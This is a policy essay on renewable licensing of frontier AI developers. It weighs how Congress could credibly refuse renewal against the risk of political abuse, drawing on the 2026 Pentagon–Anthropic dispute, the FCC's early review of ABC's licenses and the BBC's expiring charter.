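When a committee does nothing, the freeze bill goes to the floor, so that both the developers' supporters and their opponents have a reason to turn up. If the default were full renewal, supporters on the committee could get it by staying away. Opponents could do the same if the default were a lapse.

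At the earlier estimate of one new model every two months, a developer could release one or two models in the 91 days between the evidence deadline and the final vote. Developers should therefore have to report serious incidents within a day or two up to May 1, and the office should publish a short update the week before the vote. If an incident became known on April 28, members could still offer an amendment about it.

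## Who could abuse the power to refuse renewal?

If legislators might really refuse to renew a license, officials could use the weeks before it expires to ask the company for favors. A president might want a developer to drop its limits on surveillance, or to stop its model from criticizing the government. The United States has no AI license that officials could abuse this way, but in 2026 its government pressured an AI developer through a contract and a television network through its licenses.

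### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording.

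*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes two threats to Anthropic beyond the loss of its contract. The Pentagon might label the company a "supply chain risk", which would probably make other federal agencies drop it too, or it might use the Defense Production Act to gain authority over the company's products.

Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) records that more than 30 former defense officials and technology experts had asked Congress to investigate the threat. They argued that Congress had written the supply-chain power to keep out foreign adversaries, and that the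 Pentagon should not use it to punish an American company for keeping its safeguards. Dozens of researchers at Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that obeying the law was the government's job, and that it should not have to buy software whose maker had ruled out some lawful uses. An officer can't easily plan an operation around a tool that might refuse halfway through. Castro thinks that either side was entitled to walk away, as in any purchase, but that the government should not use emergency powers to force a company to accept terms it has rejected. Castro wants Congress to set the limits on military AI by statute.

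The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

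The Pentagon could take away only its own business with Anthropic and the business that came from its contractors' Pentagon work. Anthropic could still train models and sell them to everyone else. If Anthropic had held a license that expired on March 31, the administration could have threatened the whole company, and Anthropic might have given in without anyone outside learning of it.

Under the army arrangement, Congress would hold the power to refuse. A president could still threaten to veto the renewal bill, but a veto would stop every developer, so it would be a poor way to target one. The president could target a single developer more easily if a regulator whom the president can fire decides on individual licenses.

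The White House has informally controlled model releases since June 2026, which already creates some of this danger. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs before they clear it for release. It also imagines them naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The Center doesn't report that either has happened.

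### Television licenses

A license can change how a company behaves even if the government almost never refuses to renew it. American broadcast licenses are an example. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, suggested that stations could face penalties over remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, the host of a late-night show on ABC. ABC took the show off the air for almost a week.

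The next spring, President Trump and his wife publicly urged ABC to fire Kimmel. A day later, the FCC ordered the network's eight stations to apply early for renewal, according to Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026). It had not done this to a major broadcaster in 50 years. CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reports that the licenses still had two to five years to run. Carr said the review had nothing to do with Kimmel. The FCC was investigating whether diversity programs at Disney, which owns ABC, had led to racial discrimination, and Carr accused the company of stalling over documents.

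Disney sued in August. Its lawyer complained that ABC had to wait for the FCC's decision with its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*. Carr insisted that the commission had not decided anything about renewal, as Hearn (2026) reported in *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*.

On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licenses, writing that it was "not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). AliKhan counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the FCC to strip ABC of its licenses (NPR, 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*). The judge also found that Disney had answered every query in the diversity investigation. ABC did not have to lose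 a license before the court could block the review, because the fear of losing one was enough to make an ordinary broadcaster hold back.

ABC's lawyers said the network had already limited candidates' appearances on television because of the FCC. It put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube instead of television. Its daytime talk show, *The View*, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the election. ABC had an interest in blaming the FCC for these decisions, but the timing makes its explanation plausible.

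Because ABC's licenses had years left, Carr had to call them in early, and the odd timing helped ABC's case. A developer with a one-year license would come up for renewal within months of any quarrel with the president. Officials could ask hostile questions in a routine review, and the developer would find retaliation much harder to prove. Short terms let legislators respond sooner to new dangers, but they also give a vindictive government more chances to punish a developer.

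### The BBC's expiring charter

The BBC will cease to exist at the end of 2027 unless a new Royal Charter replaces its present one. Ministers draft the new charter, Parliament debates it and the Privy Council approves it. In a December 2025 consultation paper, the UK government conceded that the charter's end date creates uncertainty for the BBC and may allow political interference. It still wanted regular reviews, because the media change quickly and the public should be able to hold the BBC to account.

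The BBC has asked for a permanent charter and lighter regulation. Seenit's *BBC calls for permanent charter and less regulatory oversight* attacks the request as a way to escape accountability. *BBC Charter Review*, from the campaign group British Broadcasting Challenge, also supports making the BBC permanent. The Bank of England and the British Film Institute already have charters without end dates, although a detailed statute also governs the Bank.

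In 2015, when the BBC's previous charter had about 18 months left, ministers got the BBC to take over the cost of free television licenses for people over 75, roughly £750 million a year. In return they agreed, among other things, to let the license fee rise with inflation. Ministers got money rather than kinder news coverage, but the concession was large and the BBC was in a poor position to refuse it.

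A permanent charter would still let ministers influence the BBC's income and leadership. They choose the chair and four of the other nine non-executive board members. In October 2026 a committee of MPs called for an end to political appointments to the board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). Only 43% of the 872,000 people who answered a BBC survey thought the BBC was effective at being independent of government (Media Reform Coalition, 2026).

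Even without expiring licenses, governments can pressure AI developers, as the Pentagon did with a contract and the Commerce Department did with export controls. A licensing statute that listed the grounds for refusal might leave officials less room to make private demands than they have now. The risk is that the statute would leave their existing powers in place and add the power to refuse renewal.

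### Protection for the companies that already have licenses

In 2023, when Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable AI, many critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. That June, the investor Marc Andreessen warned that the largest AI companies were trying to form a cartel with the government's help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate the industry further, and that if everyone relied on a few models, everyone would be exposed to the same flaws.

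Tom Wheeler, who ran the FCC from 2013 to 2017, made a similar case in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million airwave licenses. It issued them to stop signals from interfering with one another, and expected broadcasters in return to provide fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. The industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of those conditions. Wheeler concluded that license holders had grown rich from their licenses and used the wealth to gain political power and protect their position.

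Wheeler also thought people would get around an AI license. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station run with a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Free models would similarly let unlicensed developers carry on. Wheeler preferred a new agency that would enforce standards on everyone who offered AI, with no special permission for the biggest companies.

The attic is a poor comparison for training a frontier model, which needs a building full of chips. Two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same city, so licensing one keeps the other out. AI licenses need not be scarce in this way, because the law could require the regulator to license every company that met the conditions.

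The conditions would still cost newcomers more relative to their size. If meeting them cost $20 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. But a newcomer would also have to pay for training. In the earlier example, renting 100,000 chips for a run at the threshold cost about $139 million, so the license would raise the cost of entry by about 14%.

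Delay could be far more expensive. If the newcomer had already rented the chips and had to wait six months for a decision, it would owe about $876 million in rent, although it could recover some by subletting them. A regulator should therefore have to answer first-time applicants by a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the applicant could take it to court but would not automatically receive a license.

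By 2026 critics also worried about favoritism. The Center for American Progress pointed out that a president could hold back one company's model and clear that of a competitor, perhaps one the president's family had invested in. This could hurt an established company as easily as a new one.

The bills before Congress differ in how they would affect newcomers. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, which gives small ones some protection. Under the MONITOR Act, an established company could keep selling its older models while it waited for approval of a new one, but a newcomer waiting for approval of its first model would have nothing to sell.

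Expiring licenses at least make established companies defend their position regularly, which Wheeler's broadcasters seldom had to do. But an annual renewal bill would give those companies a chance every year to lobby for conditions that only they could meet, such as five years of safe operation. The independent office that reports before each vote could estimate what every proposed condition would cost a new applicant. If licensing left only one or two developers, Congress would find it much harder to refuse renewal.

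### When a developer dares Congress to refuse

Suppose Congress wants a developer to let outsiders control who can run its most powerful model. The developer refuses, and warns that hospitals and the armed forces will lose their AI service if the license lapses. Congress can then renew on the developer's terms or not renew at all. Congress's threat not to renew is credible only if it would be worse off renewing on those terms than letting the license lapse.

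The table gives invented figures for one year. In it, renewing on the developer's terms carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion, so the expected harm is $20 billion. Even a full lapse leaves some risk, because insiders still hold the weights.

| What Congress does | Cost of disruption | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews on the developer's terms | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
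| Lets everything lapse, and customers have no substitute | $80 billion | $2 billion | $82 billion |
| Lets everything lapse, and rivals take over most customers | $14 billion | $2 billion | $16 billion |
| Lets only training and internal AI research lapse | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion |

If Congress could only renew the license or shut everything down, and customers had no substitute, Congress would do better to renew without its condition. The developer could foresee this, so it would have no reason to accept the condition. With either of the last two options, Congress would do better to refuse renewal, so the developer would have to take the threat of refusal seriously.

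The developer also has to weigh its own costs. If it thinks there is a probability p that Congress will refuse, it should accept the condition when

cost of the condition < p × cost of the lapse.

If a condition for renewal would cost the developer $1 billion and a full lapse would cost it $10 billion, the developer should accept the condition once it thinks the chance of refusal is above 10%. If the lapse applied only to training and would cost $4 billion, the threshold would be 25%. A partial lapse is easier for Congress to use, but it hurts the developer less, so Congress has to make its threat to refuse renewal more convincing.

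Members of Congress would probably be more timid than the table implies. If a hospital lost its service, voters would notice the next morning and blame whoever voted for the lapse, but nobody would thank members for preventing a disaster. A developer could exploit this by offering hospitals and government departments cheap service in its first years, until they could hardly manage without it. Refusing renewal once, over something modest, might make Congress's later threats more believable, but giving in several times would make them less so.

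The Pentagon could carry out its threat against Anthropic because it had other suppliers and allowed up to six months to switch. OpenAI almost immediately signed an agreement to supply the department's classified systems. Anthropic still refused to drop its limits, presumably because they mattered more to it than the contract did. Congress therefore needs a threat that it can carry out and that would take away something the developer values more than the concession.

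A developer might threaten to move abroad instead. It could copy its weights to another country in minutes, but it would need years to build new data centers there, and Congress could ban the export of both chips and weights. A threat to build its next data center abroad is more believable. During the Pentagon dispute, Castro worried that some companies would leave the federal market and others would weaken their safeguards to stay in it. If Congress bargained over renewal as the Pentagon bargained over the contract, it could end up with less careful developers.

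Developers will also say that a lapse would let China win. How true this is depends on how far ahead they are. If American developers have an eight-month lead and a lapse stops all of them from training for three months, the lead falls to about five months. With a two-month lead, the same lapse would put foreign developers in front. If Congress refused to renew only the leading company's license and an American rival was one month behind, the country's lead would at first shrink by only a month.

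Either side of a dispute can use the argument about competitiveness. The OpenAI and Google researchers who supported Anthropic said that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company would itself damage American competitiveness. Congress should therefore ask for the estimated lead, the length of the proposed lapse and the number of companies it would affect. Its independent office should check the answers before the vote.

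### Making refusal both usable and hard to abuse

Some safeguards against one kind of abuse make another kind easier. If Congress and the regulator can refuse a license without closing hospitals, a stubborn developer has less power over them. But a president who wants a favor can then threaten the developer more convincingly. A law that makes refusal less disruptive therefore also has to limit the grounds for it.

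**Published criteria** would help most with the licenses a regulator issues to individual companies. The law could allow refusal for poor security, late incident reports or false statements to inspectors. It could forbid the regulator to consider a model's output about politicians or whether the company will sell to the army. Carr's stated concern about discrimination shows the limits of such a list, because an official who wants to punish a company can look for a permitted reason. The law should therefore also ban reviews before the scheduled date and make officials publish every contact with a developer about its renewal.

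Judicial review worked for ABC, but the injunction came almost seven months after the FCC's order. Anthropic waited almost six months for a ruling in its favor in California and nearly seven for one against it in Washington. A developer with a one-year license could lose more than half its term waiting for a ruling, and its customers might not come back.

A court could freeze the license while the developer challenges a refusal to renew it. The developer could keep serving customers and using its existing models but could not train a larger one. That would protect a company facing retaliation without rewarding a careless company for dragging out the lawsuit.

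Courts can't make Congress pass a renewal bill, and officials don't always comply with court orders promptly. In October 2026 a judge ordered the White House to stop excluding CNN, MS NOW and Politico in retaliation for their reporting. The administration appealed, and the following month NPR found that the White House was still limiting the outlets' access.

**Having several licensees** protects customers when one company loses its license. If six developers of equal size share the market and one leaves, the other five each need 20% more capacity. With three developers, the remaining two each need 50% more, and with two, the other has to double its capacity. The departing company's chips could supply much of that capacity, but customers would still have to move to another model. Hospitals, utilities and the armed forces should therefore have to run their essential work on a second company's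 model for a few days every year. They would find out what breaks before Congress votes, and Congress could better estimate how much disruption a refusal would cause. Neither backup models nor spare capacity would help if the general permission lapsed and every developer had to stop.

A partial lapse would solve that problem by stopping training first and cutting off customers only later. It would also be easier to abuse, because voters would hardly notice a political punishment that only stopped a company from building its next model. So the regulator should have to justify, at a hearing and on published grounds, stopping one company's training while its rivals continue. Congress could still stop training across the industry by declining to renew the part of the general permission that covers it.
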